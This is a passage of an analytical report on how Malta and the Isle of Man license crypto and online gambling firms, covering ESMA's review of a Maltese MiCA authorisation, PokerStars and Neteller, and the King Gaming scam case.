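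Biedermann and Moncada, both at the University of Malta, disagree, arguing that academics and journalists lumped the Act in with tax havens when it had persuaded an industry that avoided regulators to submit to one. They tested the hypotheses that the Act complied with the EU's anti-money-laundering directives and that it was a competitive framework, meaning one good enough for the EU to adopt. They used text-mining software to find the most common words in the Act, three EU directives and the European Commission's 2020 proposal for EU-wide crypto rules, drew keywords from them, and then coded 458 passages by hand. The record-keeping duty on class 4 licensees matched the one in the EU directive, and the Commission's proposal, like Malta's law, included white papers and a designated licensing authority. Biedermann and Moncada could reject neither hypothesis.

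This evidence is about the wording of laws. Biedermann and Moncada say their method cannot establish whether any given company in Malta obeyed the rules. The critics' complaint is about companies that the licence conditions did not yet bind, so the Act could be strict even if oversight was lax for two years.

The study's claim about influence is weaker than its claim about compliance. Buttigieg told BusinessNow.mt that Malta based the Act on existing EU laws covering investment services, prospectuses, transparency and market abuse. The Commission's drafters worked from the same laws, so similarities would be expected even if none of them had read the Maltese Act. White papers were also common in token sales before Malta required them. The study also puts the European Banking Authority at the centre of EU licensing, but under the final regulation national regulators license exchanges and other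 service firms, and the Banking Authority supervises only the large issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

The capital requirements in the table are a better argument that Malta's rules were strict. An exchange needed €730,000 under the 2018 rules, compared with the EU minimum of €150,000.

### An EU licence in four weeks

EU law allows a crypto firm licensed in Malta to operate across the bloc, and Malta is still arguing for the same treatment of its gambling licences. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to exchanges, custodians and similar firms since 30 December 2024. Under its "passporting" rules, a firm authorised by one member state can serve customers in all the others, and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each national regulator can therefore admit firms to a market of 30 countries.

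On 27 January 2025, four weeks after the rules took effect, the MFSA authorised OKX and Crypto.com, another large exchange. The Dutch regulator had approved a handful of firms, including the payments company MoonPay, on the day the rules began, so CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* is wrong to describe the Maltese licences as the first of their kind. Malta was still very quick to license firms of that size. By July it had issued five of the EU's 39 authorisations for crypto service firms, behind Germany with 12 and the Netherlands with 11. Per resident, Malta had issued about sixty times as many as Germany.

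The four-week process was less careless than it sounds. OKX's Maltese company and Crypto.com had both held licences under the 2018 Act for several years, and MiCA allowed regulators to use a simplified procedure for firms that already had a national licence. The MFSA (2025) explains that seven years of supervising crypto firms under a similar law had let it "build efficiency" into the process. A first-mover regime is supposed to bring this benefit, but that experience also means the regulator cannot claim that these companies were new to it.

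OKX in particular had a record of compliance failures. On 24 February 2025, four weeks after the MFSA authorised OKX's Maltese company, Okcoin Europe, the exchange's operator pleaded guilty in the United States to running an unlicensed money-transmission business and agreed to pay about $500 million. In April Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit fined Okcoin Europe about €1.1 million for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. The Unit had found these in a 2023 inspection, well before the MFSA granted the EU-wide authorisation, though it recognised that the company had improved a good deal since. The fine was more than the MFSA's total penalties across all financial sectors in 2024, which were €926,485, or in 2025, which were €570,673 according to The Malta Independent's *MFSA imposed €570,673 in penalties in 2025* (2026).

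### What ESMA found lacking

In April 2025 the board of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, decided to review how Malta had authorised one crypto firm. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report* notes that the review never names the firm and that one purpose was to prevent regulatory arbitrage. OKX did not confirm that it was the firm reviewed, according to Cryptonewz (2025), and the MFSA declined to comment on particular operators. The timing suggests that the firm was OKX or Crypto.com, but that is a guess.

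ESMA published its findings on 10 July 2025. It graded the MFSA on three things:

- Staff, expertise and organisation fully met expectations.
- Supervision of the firm after authorisation largely met them.
- The authorisation itself met them only partially.

The MFSA granted the licence with material issues unresolved. BusinessNow.mt lists the firm's business plan, possible conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls against money laundering. According to CoinGeek, the weakness in the business plan concerned growth and how the firm would take on new clients, a significant issue to leave open for a company about to gain access to 30 countries. ESMA concluded that the process "should have been more thorough" and should have taken longer.

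Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that the reviewers could not understand why the MFSA had not made the firm fix its main deficiencies before the authorisation took effect. A regulator has more bargaining power before it grants a licence, because the firm loses customers with each week of delay and will do nearly anything the regulator asks. Afterwards the regulator has to order, inspect and fine, and the firm can appeal.

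ESMA found, surprisingly, that Malta had enough staff. The MFSA's workforce had more than doubled since 2018, to 550. A senior official quoted by Reuters had wondered how one of the EU's smallest members, with fewer staff than its bigger peers, could approve so many firms so fast. Despite having the staff and knowing the sector well, the MFSA authorised a firm with known problems and planned to resolve them afterwards. ESMA did not determine whether the wish to be early played a part, but that is the obvious suspicion, and the incentive had existed since 2018.

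One review of one firm is weak evidence about a whole regime, and ESMA presumably did not pick the case at random. Without reviews of German and Dutch authorisations, it is unclear whether Malta was unusually hasty or just the first to be reviewed. Part of ESMA's advice, however, was for every national regulator. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA peer review report issuing CASP oversight recommendations under MiCAR* (2025), regulators should plan for a firm's growth, examine conflicts between its services, check its computer systems before authorising it, especially those that hold customers' tokens, and make sure it does not pass off unregulated products as regulated ones.

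The MFSA welcomed the report as confirming that it was "largely meeting expectations". That is a fair average of the three grades, but the lowest is for authorisation, the part other countries rely on most. A French or Austrian regulator has no say in the authorisation and receives only a notice that the firm is coming. Buttigieg said the MFSA would carry out all the recommendations by the end of September 2025 and have its internal auditors confirm this.

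### Who should supervise

In September 2025 the markets regulators of France, Italy and Austria jointly called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly, arguing that national regulators were applying MiCA in markedly different ways. They also wanted independent cybersecurity audits before authorisation and tighter rules on firms that pass European customers' orders to platforms outside the EU. The head of the French regulator told Reuters that France might refuse to honour a crypto licence granted by another member state, a step she likened to an atomic weapon. MiCA probably would not allow this.

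Malta objected at once. The MFSA argued that central supervision would add a layer of bureaucracy just when the EU was trying to become more competitive. It prefers "supervisory convergence", in which national authorities keep their powers but learn to use them alike, partly through reviews such as ESMA's. Malta has a commercial stake in this answer, but it is a reasonable one, since the supervisors with seven years' experience of crypto firms were in Malta and ESMA had just given them full marks for expertise. The counterargument is the usual one against point-of-supply licensing, and it is more pressing here because convergence takes years, while a passport lets a firm operate across the EU immediately.

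On 4 December 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its capital markets package, that ESMA supervise every crypto service firm in the EU, large or small. This went further than the three regulators had asked and would have ended the MFSA's role as a gatekeeper.

While governments argued over this, MiCA's transition period ended. Firms that had operated under national rules before the end of 2024 could continue until 1 July 2026 at the latest, and those without an authorisation then had to withdraw. Cyprus Mail's *Licence, logo or lookalike?* (2026) describes how customers who had to move their assets as a result became targets for companies pretending to hold a licence. Malta has had the same problem. On 7 December 2026, BusinessNow.mt reported an MFSA warning about a suspected clone of a licensed crypto firm.

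On 9 October 2026, EU finance ministers settled on a narrower plan that would move only the most significant cross-border crypto firms to ESMA straight away, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Austria's finance minister accepted the compromise although it did not meet all of his country's concerns (APA-OTS, *Marterbauer*, 2026). On 7 December, the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a version that also limits ESMA to "significant" crypto firms. National authorities would keep some duties while ESMA builds up its capacity, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026), which rather supports Malta's point about where the expertise is. Parliament and the governments still have to negotiate a final text.

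How much Malta loses will depend on the definition of "significant". MiCA already uses the word for firms with at least 15 million active users in the EU, and a threshold that high would leave most or all of Malta's licensees under its own regulator. New companies will normally start below any size threshold, so national regulators will still decide whether to let them in, and ESMA will take over only once they have grown past it. Malta would therefore still handle authorisation for those firms, the stage at which ESMA found its work deficient.

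## Isle of Man: the 2001 gambling law, PokerStars and crypto registration

The Isle of Man has never belonged to the EU, so its gambling licensees cannot use Malta's argument for serving players across the bloc. But the island taxed company profits at 0%, and until 2014 Britain let Manx licensees advertise to British customers without a British licence. American prosecutors also had difficulty reaching companies there, and two of the island's best-known companies came to depend on that.

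### One Act, five licences

The Online Gambling Regulation Act 2001 provides for five types of licence. The fees in the table come from the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *Online Gambling Licence Fees*, in force since July 2023. The duties come from the Isle of Man Financial Intelligence Unit.

| Licence | Annual fee | What the holder may do | Who identifies the players |
|---|---|---|---|
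| Full | £36,750 | Take players directly, and host white labels and sub-licensees | The holder, for its own players and its white labels' |
| Sub-licence | £5,250 | Take players directly, using another licensee's games | The holder |
| Network | £52,500 | Everything a full licence allows, and accept players from foreign partner operators | The holder for its own players, the partner for the rest |
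| Software supplier | £36,750 | Supply games and platforms to operators | Nobody, since it has no players |
| Token-based software supplier | £52,500 | Supply blockchain-based software | Nobody, since it has no players |

A new firm can start cheaply on a sub-licence because it needs no games of its own. The sub-licence ties the firm to one full or network licensee, according to the law firm Appleby's *Guide to Gambling Law in the Isle of Man 2026* (2026). The network licence, added in 2011, lets operators in different countries seat their players at the same poker tables, which makes it easier to find a game and allows bigger prizes. In its terms, the Gambling Supervision Commission expects each foreign partner to check its players to Manx standards.

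The two software licences are optional, since a supplier can do the same work on the island without one. If a supplier applies, the regulator checks its owners' integrity and competence, and a licensed supplier may show the licence to business partners anywhere. The licences carry some conditions of their own, but the island's anti-money-laundering code for gambling does not cover these firms, so they get the reputation of a Manx licence with fewer of its duties.

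Operators must appoint a local official and keep their player registration and game servers on the island, which gives the regulator someone to question and equipment to inspect. The Commission may also reject a firm that wants only a nominal presence to make its sister companies look legitimate.

In 2011–12 the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission had five inspectors and took an average of ten days to process an application, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. Its *Annual Report 2011* (2012) lists 40 active online licensees and sets out a plan for one operator visit a month, so each firm could expect a visit about once every three years. Inspectors also checked websites weekly, and finances and significant events quarterly. The Commission collected £2.07 million in fees and duty that year and spent £630,000, so it could have doubled its budget and still made a surplus.

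The government reported that the online gambling industry grew 15% in 2004. By 2010 it produced 9.1% of national income, more than double its share two years earlier. Any government decision in 2011 on how to treat a large operator therefore involved an industry on which much of the island already relied. The regulator called online gambling the third biggest contributor to the economy in 2012, and by 2022–23 its share of national income was about 14%.

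### Neteller

Two Canadians, Stephen Lawrence and John Lefebvre, founded Neteller in 1999 to move money between gamblers and gambling sites. The company based itself on the Isle of Man and listed its shares in London in April 2004. In its offering documents, the company acknowledged that US law prohibited promoting online gambling and that its directors risked prosecution there. It processed $7.3 billion in 2005, according to *U.S. Charges Two Founders of Payment Services Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2007). About 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2006 came from North America, and three quarters of that came from the United States, or roughly 64% of the total.

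On 15 January 2007 US authorities arrested Lawrence in the US Virgin Islands and Lefebvre in California. Both had pleaded guilty by July, when the company admitted wrongdoing and agreed to forfeit $136 million. It also agreed to return about $94 million that it held for American customers in a foreign bank, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Isle of Man-Based Internet Payment Company NETeller PLC Admits Criminal Wrongdoing* (2007). Six months after the arrests, the customers were still waiting for this money.

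The Manx government could have known about the risks of Neteller's business. In August 2005, sixteen months after the company warned its investors about them, officials cited its arrival as a milestone in their gambling strategy. Companies elsewhere also did this kind of business. PayPal, an American company, had agreed in 2003 to forfeit $10 million to settle similar allegations.

### PokerStars

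That praise came when PokerStars, then the world's largest site for poker tournaments, moved to the island. In the Isle of Man Government's *PokerStars.com Strikes Lucky With Move to the Isle of Man* (2005), the Treasury minister attributed the industry's growing interest to zero tax and the island's reputation, credit rating and telecommunications. PokerStars' spokesperson cited infrastructure and a regulatory structure that allowed the company "to operate to its full potential".

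In October 2006 the United States made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept most payments for unlawful online gambling. The leading poker company in the American market left. PokerStars stayed because its lawyers thought the new law did not cover poker, though the Justice Department openly disagreed. By early 2010 close to 50,000 people were playing on the site on busy days, about five times the number four years earlier, according to *The End Of Elusion For PokerStars*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that drew on leaked emails from the law firm Appleby.

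Most American banks would not knowingly process the payments. Prosecutors alleged that PokerStars therefore used middlemen who disguised deposits as purchases from fake online shops selling things like jewellery and golf balls. According to a company document from May 2009, the names on these payments "strongly imply the transaction has nothing to do with PokerStars".

On 15 April 2011, which players call Black Friday, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of eleven people, including PokerStars' founder, Isai Scheinberg. They also sued PokerStars and two rivals in a civil case and seized their web addresses, but did not indict PokerStars. According to the magazine Card Player, the Manx regulator announced that PokerStars' licence status "remains unchanged" and that it was trying to make sure players could withdraw their money.

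PokerStars settled in July 2012 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to forfeit $547 million and repay about $184 million to foreign customers of Full Tilt Poker, a rival that had not kept enough money to pay its players (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement*, 2012). Scheinberg lived for years on the Isle of Man, and the United States could not extradite him from there. Swiss police arrested him in 2019, and he pleaded guilty in March 2020 to running an illegal gambling business. He admitted that he knew the U.S. government's position when he decided to continue (U.S. Attorney's Office, *PokerStars Founder Pleads Guilty*). The judge sentenced him to time served and a $30,000 fine, Isle of Man Today reported.

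Staying in the American market seems to have been profitable. Scheinberg's son Mark forfeited $50 million in 2013 and received $3.7 billion for his stake when the business was sold in 2014.

### The players' money

The island had required operators to protect players' money since the early days of the Act, and detailed rules took effect on 20 December 2010, less than four months before Black Friday. The Isle of Man Treasury's *Online Gambling (Participants' Money) Regulations 2010* require an operator either to pay players' money into a bank account with "client account" in its name and hold it on trust for them, or to cover what it owes with another approved safeguard, such as a bank guarantee. An insolvent operator cannot take money out of the client account without the regulator's consent, except in good faith to preserve the fund.

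The rules also require the operator to top up the account. Suppose players' balances add up to £10 million, but £400,000 of their deposits is still with a card processor. The operator must add £400,000 of its own, so that the protected money covers every balance even if the processor never pays.

PokerStars was able to repay its players after the indictment. On 20 April 2011 it agreed with the prosecutors to reopen its site so that Americans could withdraw their money, and it began repayments a week later. By 13 May it had returned more than $100 million, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *After deal, PokerStars returns $100 million to gamblers* (2011). The regulator reports that players could withdraw everything within two weeks of the indictment, and credits the island's law for this.

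The law probably deserves only part of the credit for PokerStars having its players' money when it was indicted. In 2005, as it was moving to the island, the company said publicly that the Royal Bank of Scotland managed separate accounts covering players' balances. It was also very profitable, and could afford to forfeit $547 million a year after the indictment. The prosecutors wanted refunds too, and stated that they had never frozen individual players' accounts. Still, the company did not choose the date of the indictment, and it had the players' money on that day.

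In its report for 2011–12, the regulator acknowledges that the recession put several licensees out of business, lists three that had closed, and says that no player lost money. This is the regulator's own account of its work, but it does include some detail on complaints. The regulator counted 263 from players that year and resolved all but three, where the complainant stopped replying.

### Breaking American law and endangering customers

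PokerStars offered a service that the American government considered illegal, and it paid its customers in full. Neteller's customers had to wait for their money, but the company still had it. Both belong in the category of firms that break the law where their customers live. Neither lost its customers' money, although news reports of Black Friday tended to group PokerStars with Full Tilt Poker, which could not repay its players.

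The two kinds of risk are still connected, because a firm that breaks the law in its customers' country exposes their money to seizure there. In 2009 prosecutors froze accounts holding at least $30 million that payment middlemen owed to 27,000 American players, many of them PokerStars customers. The top-up rule, introduced a year later, protects deposits on their way to the operator. It would protect a payout on its way back only if the operator's records still showed the money as the player's.

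PokerStars' lawyers were worried about seizure too. In February 2010 a partner in Appleby's Manx office asked colleagues in Hong Kong, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and other offshore centres how their courts would respond to an American injunction. The players' money was then in a single fund on the Isle of Man. Appleby set up companies to keep American players' funds apart, but Black Friday came before any money moved.

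The case for licensing such a firm is that a home regulator enforces its own law, under which online poker was legal, and that lawyers disagreed about what the American law covered. This is a fair defence of offering the game, but not of inventing jewellery shops to deceive banks, which is dishonest under anyone's law. A fit-and-proper check is meant to test honesty. In April 2011 the regulator had only allegations, so leaving the licence in place while customers withdrew their money made sense. In its next annual report, the regulator praised the repayment but did not discuss whether the company's managers were still fit to run it.

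### Who came, and why

In April 2012 the licensees included large bookmakers such as Paddy Power and BoyleSports, and many small firms. Most came for ordinary commercial reasons, such as tax, access to the British market and a respectable regulator. The regulator was wary of firms that wanted only access to the British market, and expected them to move a significant part of their operations to the island.

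Neteller and PokerStars were both established businesses with American customers before they succeeded on the Isle of Man, so the island did not create their legal risk. It did give them a reputable base from which to keep taking that risk. Neteller had described the risk in its own prospectus, and PokerStars' American business was publicly known, so the regulator had not missed a hidden owner, as Malta's had with Betuniq. The island accepted firms that were breaking American law, or were likely to, and it seems not to have counted that against them.

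PokerStars surrendered its Manx licence after almost 20 years. Manx Radio's *PokerStars surrenders Isle of Man licence* reported that its owner had decided it no longer needed the licence, and that players continued under a British one. The Manx licence had lost much of its value when Britain began licensing gambling firms according to where their customers were.

### Crypto firms register, and most need no licence

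The Isle of Man began supervising crypto firms in October 2015, three years before Malta's Act took effect. Firms that exchange, transfer or hold crypto for customers must register with the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority, which supervises them only for money laundering and terrorist financing. A firm that also provides financial services such as taking deposits, investment business or money transmission needs a licence and must follow the full financial rule book, according to the Authority's *Virtual Asset Service Provider Activity* (2024). Registration therefore gives customers some information about how a firm handles dirty money but very little about whether it can repay what it owes. Malta's licence, by contrast, required an exchange to hold capital.

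The government published its assessment of the crypto sector on 29 April 2026. It rated the money-laundering risk as medium, compared with medium-high in 2020, and the risks of financing terrorism or weapons programmes as very low. The main threats, listed in the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *VA and VASP Sector Risk Assessment Released* (2026), include:

- online fraud, such as fake investments and romance scams
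- ransomware and other attacks on crypto firms
- illegal online gambling
- criminals' growing use of USDT, a token pegged to the US dollar

According to Isle of Man Today, the assessment attributes the moderate rating partly to the sector's small size and low transaction volumes, and it found no registered firm offering coins designed to hide who is paying whom. Since October 2024, firms have had to send details of the payer and the recipient with each crypto transfer. The government issued the rating itself, five months before MONEYVAL's evaluators arrived.

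No registered crypto firm has been nearly as prominent as PokerStars. The official summary provides evidence about money laundering, but it names no registered crypto firms and gives no figures for closures or customers' losses, so it doesn't show how the firms' customers have fared.

The regulators worry more about crypto when gambling firms accept it. Ten online gambling operators had some exposure to crypto, and the Commission treats such firms as medium-high to high risk for supervision. They may accept crypto only if a regulated firm converts it into ordinary money. According to Focus Gaming News' *Isle of Man regulator lifts gambling money laundering risk level*, the gambling sector's money laundering risk rating has risen from medium to medium-high in five years. The latest assessment cites concerns about Southeast Asian criminal networks.

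## Isle of Man: how scam groups came to hold gambling licences

The island's concern about Southeast Asian criminal networks stems largely from one licensee, King Gaming, an online casino operator that held a Manx licence for seven years. In late 2023 a Chinese court convicted six people of defrauding investors in China while they worked for one of King Gaming's sister companies in Douglas, the island's capital. The court named the group's owner as a co-founder of the scam operation. The case differed from that of PokerStars, which had broken a foreign law but still paid its customers.

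### King Gaming, from licence to raid

The Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission licensed King Gaming on 13 June 2017, according to its *Cancellation of Gambling Licence for King Gaming Limited* (2024). King Gaming's founders were Mark Robson, who had previously led the Manx government's work on e-gaming, and a Chinese national known on the island as Bill Morgan. In October 2019 the Commission licensed an associated operator, Dalmine.

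The BBC's *China scam run from Isle of Man* reports that a trust set up by Morgan held all the companies in the group, and that layers of paperwork hid his name. It drew on leaked documents, court papers and interviews with insiders. Morgan was also known as Liang Lingfei and had a Dominican passport. But he was easy to find in person, since he had a Manx investment visa and went to company events. The Commission has declined to comment until the criminal case ends, so it is unclear which of his names it checked.

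In late 2021 nearly 100 people moved from the Philippines to Douglas to work for Manx Internet Commerce (MIC), a sister company of King Gaming. They worked first in the dining room and lounge of a seaside hotel, then in former bank offices. The Chinese court found that MIC staff ran a "pig-butchering" investment scam from Douglas between January 2022 and January 2023. In this type of scam, fraudsters slowly win a victim's trust before taking their money.

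The staff worked in teams that drew people in China into chat groups about investing, where one member posed as a teacher and the others as successful pupils. The teacher then recommended an investment platform that the team secretly controlled, and the victims' deposits disappeared. The court counted at least 12 victims, who lost about £4.17 million, and said it could not verify the full total.

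Chinese courts convict nearly everyone who comes to trial, and the evidence included the defendants' confessions, so the findings deserve some caution. But the court also had chat logs and travel and financial records, and the BBC found its own evidence that many of the workers from the Philippines took part. Liang was not a defendant and had no representative at the hearings. He did not reply to the BBC.

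The scammers needed only a messaging app and a fake investment site, not a casino. King Gaming's licence gave the group a respectable reason to be on the island, rent offices and bring in staff.

The group planned to bring in many more staff. In June 2023 it won planning approval, on appeal, for a £70 million headquarters with offices for about 330 staff and accommodation for up to 150. The developers' spokesperson called it the largest single private investment on the island. The planning officer noted that the resident staff would typically come from the Far East on transfer visas, which let a company move its own employees between countries. Isle of Man Today reported that immigration officials had approved hundreds of visas for companies linked to King Gaming. Police found only about 40 staff when they raided the offices, so some of the others had presumably gone home or never travelled.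 The government refused to say exactly how many visas it had approved while the investigation continued, and began a review of past applications.

The raid took place early on 24 April 2024. Auclair's *The earthquake* describes an officer climbing a ladder and forcing his way in through a first-floor window. Police arrested seven people that day and three more on 16 May, and bailed all ten. The Commission suspended the licences of King Gaming and Dalmine on the day of the raid and cancelled them on 24 July without giving reasons.

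The group's crypto business closed faster. Soteria Solutions, a company that converted crypto, shared directors and officers with King Gaming. The island's Financial Services Authority suspended it the day after the first arrests and deregistered it on 1 May, according to Vixio's *Isle Of Man Cancels Online Gambling Licences In Crime Probe* (2024). In August, receivers took over companies in the group at the attorney general's request.

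By June 2026, more than two years after the raid, the authorities had charged no one. In July the chief minister, Alfred Cannan, told parliament that a "large and complex" criminal investigation was still under way. No Manx court has tested the evidence, and the only convictions are the six in China.

### Bloomberg's findings and the government's replies

In June 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on a cache of King Gaming's emails. Isle of Man Today and Manx News' *Major Investigation into Island’s eGaming Regulation* (2026) both summarise it. The table lists the investigation's main allegations alongside the official replies.

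| Bloomberg's allegation | Official reply |
|---|---|
| King Gaming fired a director days after he raised concerns internally. He offered the Commission evidence that a large network of unauthorised gambling sites ran on the company's server. The Commission promised a follow-up meeting but never held it, and did not raise the matter with King Gaming. | The government calls it "categorically false" that political or economic pressure compromised supervision. |
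| A Commission inspector kept inspecting King Gaming after applying for a job there and receiving a formal offer, and later joined the company. | The Commission's chief executive, Mark Rutherford, sees no problem with regulators joining companies they once monitored, and says that stopping them would impinge on their rights. |
| King Gaming secured £5.92 million in state funds and tax breaks to relocate up to 200 foreign workers and build its headquarters. | The government gave King Gaming no financial support, directly or indirectly. |
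| Immigration officials approved transfer visas for workers whose Philippine permits were for a company linked to organised crime. | The government is strengthening the immigration rules so that nobody can exploit the transfer route in this way. |

Only the reply about money directly contradicts the allegation. The reply and the allegation could still both be true if officials approved the support and the raid came before they paid it, but that is a guess. Rutherford defends a career move but does not address the more serious complaint, that the inspector kept inspecting a future employer. The government's statement, printed in Manx Radio's *Government responds after damning Bloomberg report*, does not mention the whistleblower.

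If Bloomberg's account is accurate, the whistleblower's case is the most damaging of the four. A regulator has an excuse for missing hidden ownership, because the paperwork is designed to fool it. Here, though, a former director had come to the Commission's office and offered to go through the evidence. The emails also appear to show that Morgan afterwards asked for Robson's resignation.

Some of Bloomberg's other evidence is weaker. It named McKenzie Fox, a recruitment agency that did business with King Gaming and whose founder is Cannan's ex-wife. *Recruitment boss defends dealings with firm at centre of gaming scandal* (Darbyshire, 2026) reports the agency's boss as saying that, to her knowledge, it had not been party to any wrongdoing. On an island this small, most recruiters would have met someone connected to a minister.

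Joney Faragher, a member of parliament, asked for an independent inquiry into the government's decisions. Cannan answered that the criminal investigation prevented one, and that a government with only days left could not start one anyway. He suggested that parliament could set up its own committee (Curphey, 2026, *Should the government's role in the gambling sector be independently investigated?*). Faragher replied that an inquiry into policy could run alongside a criminal case, which is possible with some care about witnesses. Without an inquiry, the public is left to choose between leaked emails and a short government statement.

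### Prince Group and TGP Europe

Chen Zhi was chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with interests in property, casinos and a bank. He was also the beneficial owner of Ableton Prestige Global, a gaming company on the Isle of Man, according to *US officials reveal Isle of Man's role in major global crime operation* (Darbyshire, 2026). Darbyshire does not mention a licence, so Ableton may not have held one.

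In October 2025 American prosecutors indicted Chen, and the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on 146 targets linked to his group. The US Treasury alleges that the group ran at least ten scam compounds, where people reported beatings and other abuse. On the same day Manx police raided two homes on the island owned by Thet Li, who was on the American sanctions list and was later sanctioned by Britain too. Cambodia arrested Chen on 6 January 2026 and extradited him to China. At a conference on the island in August, American officials praised the joint operation as a model of cooperation. The police seem to deserve that praise, but nobody has publicly explained how Chen came to own a Manx gaming company.

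TGP Europe, a white-label provider registered on the island, got into trouble with the British regulator. Betting brands aimed at Asian countries where gambling is illegal could operate in Britain under TGP Europe's licence. One of them, 138.com, became a partner of the football club Newcastle United in 2013. According to SBC News, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) suggested in January 2024 that Alvin Chau had at some point controlled TGP Europe. Chau ran Suncity, once the world's largest organiser of gambling trips for rich players, and is serving 18 years in prison for offences connected with illegal betting.

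Britain's Gambling Commission fined TGP Europe £316,250 in April 2023 for failures in its anti-money-laundering and social-responsibility controls. In May 2025 TGP Europe gave up its British licence rather than pay a further £3.3 million penalty and make the improvements the Commission required. Britain's regulator has far more staff and money than the island's, yet it also allowed these brands into its market. This is some evidence that the Isle of Man's problem comes partly from the industry itself.

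### What the regulator's own cases add

The Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission publishes statements about its enforcement cases, and since 2024 there have been a lot more of them.

| Licensee | Licence held | Outcome | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Gaming | June 2017 to July 2024 | Cancelled | None published |
| Dalmine | October 2019 to July 2024 | Cancelled | None published |
| Metagrow Solutions | March 2023 to December 2024 | Cancelled, owner barred | Singapore jailed the owner for conspiring to obtain about 9,000 people's personal data |
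| Boldwood Software | November 2022 to May 2025 | Surrendered, owner barred | Evidence that the owner associated with criminals |
| Celton Manx | August 2008 to May 2025 | Surrendered, £3,937,500 penalty | Anti-money-laundering failures, some of them systemic |
| BMO Manx | August 2021 to August 2023 | £700,000 penalty | About 20 failures, including checks on high-risk customers |
| CyberHorizon | March 2021 to September 2023 | £140,000 penalty | Kept customers who had not met the checks |
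| SK IOM | From May 2016 | £70,000 penalty | Anti-money-laundering failures, since fixed |

Boldwood's owner, Phua Cheng Wan, has no criminal convictions. The Commission investigated him using publicly available material and concluded that he was associated with "bad actors". He acknowledged the facts, and the Commission barred him from the island's gambling sector indefinitely. Boldwood surrendered its licence in May 2025, a few weeks before the Commission was due to consider cancelling it. The Commission's statement does not date the material, but if it was already public in November 2022, a more careful search could have kept Boldwood out.

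Celton Manx, a different sort of case, had held a licence for just over 16 years when an inspection in October 2024 found the failures, which the company admitted. The company maintains that its own enquiries found no money laundering and no harm to customers. The Commission has neither confirmed nor disputed this, because it looked only at whether the company had followed the rules. The penalty was more than 25 times the total that Malta's gambling regulator imposed on all its licensees in 2025.

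The inspections of BMO Manx and CyberHorizon began in May and June 2023, almost a year before the King Gaming raid. The Commission had therefore started to get tougher before the scandal broke, which supports its account.

Foreign authorities acted against King Gaming's staff, Metagrow's owner and Chen Zhi before the Isle of Man did. But the Commission found the problems at Boldwood and Celton Manx itself, both after April 2024. In Malta, as in the first three cases, foreign authorities acted first, with the Italian police moving before the regulator.

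King Gaming, Dalmine, Metagrow and Boldwood are the licensees in the table whose ownership or control is in doubt. The island had 84 online gambling licences in force in 2025, and 55 companies have left since the raid, so these four are roughly 3% to 5% of the firms that held a licence in that period. That is close to Malta's 3.6%, which is a similarly rough estimate.

### How the checks let them through

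The first difficulty is establishing who owns a company. The Isle of Man Government's *National Statement on eGaming and Financial Crime* (2025) warns about structures in which one firm supplies nominee directors, another the money-laundering reporting officer and another the banking. Each firm may do its job properly without knowing who is behind the company. King Gaming also had a trust and an owner with two names. Officials already knew its founder from government, which probably made the application look safer than it was.

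A fit-and-proper check also goes out of date. The UN office reported in October 2024 that a co-founder of King Gaming's parent group had strong connections to Zhao Wei, who controls a special economic zone in Laos and is under American sanctions over suspected drug and human trafficking. Its evidence includes publicity material from a ceremony in December 2018, where Zhao appointed the co-founder president of a chamber of commerce. The ceremony took place 18 months after the Commission licensed King Gaming but ten months before it licensed Dalmine, so a new search for the second application might have found the connection. The UN office identified the co-founder only by a code, and the Chinese court papers name two co-founders, but Bloomberg attributes links with the Laotian zone to Morgan.

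Software licences create a separate problem. The government introduced new rules for them in 2019, and by May 2025 they made up 49% of the island's licences. Software suppliers have no players, so inspectors have no customers' passports or betting records to examine. Suppose a criminal group owns both a betting site in a country with no regulator and a licensed software firm on the island. The site takes in £10 million of stolen money disguised as bets and pays £3 million of it to the software firm as a fee for games. The island firm can then show its bank a contract, an invoice and a respectable licence. To catch this, an inspector would have to find out whether the games are worth £3 million and where the site got its money, and the evidence on the second point is in another country.

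Network licences, a further 16% of the total, have a related weakness because foreign partners check the players. The regulator cannot visit a call centre in Manila or interview gamblers in China, where gambling is illegal and few would want to talk to a regulator. MIC's victims also lived in China, and Chinese authorities eventually prosecuted six of the people who had defrauded them.

Focus Gaming News' *Isle of Man ups risk level of online gaming* reports that the government estimated 32% of the sector's assumed clients were in higher-risk countries before 2024, but only 3.2% in the second quarter of 2024. A tenfold fall in such a short time may partly reflect a change in how the government counted.

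The government also wanted growth. It says online gambling makes up about 16% of the island's GDP and directly provides more than 1,000 jobs, so King Gaming's planned 330 office staff would have equalled almost a third of that workforce. Manx Radio's *Video report scrutinises oversight and background checks* describes a Financial Times film, which argued that the Isle of Man saw a "business opportunity" to attract credible operators when the Philippines cracked down on illegal ones. Some honest firms surely wanted to leave the Philippines, but a crackdown pushes out more bad firms than good ones. The island was therefore recruiting from a worse pool than usual, and it needed stricter screening just to keep the quality of its licensees the same.

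John Webster, a former government economist who started one of the island's first gambling sites, told Bloomberg it was obvious in retrospect that a place courting such markets has to be extremely careful. The government gave a compatible explanation in March 2025, arguing that the island's established finance and gambling sectors and its links to the United Kingdom make it attractive to criminal groups (Isle of Man Government (2025)).

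### The United Nations and the regulator

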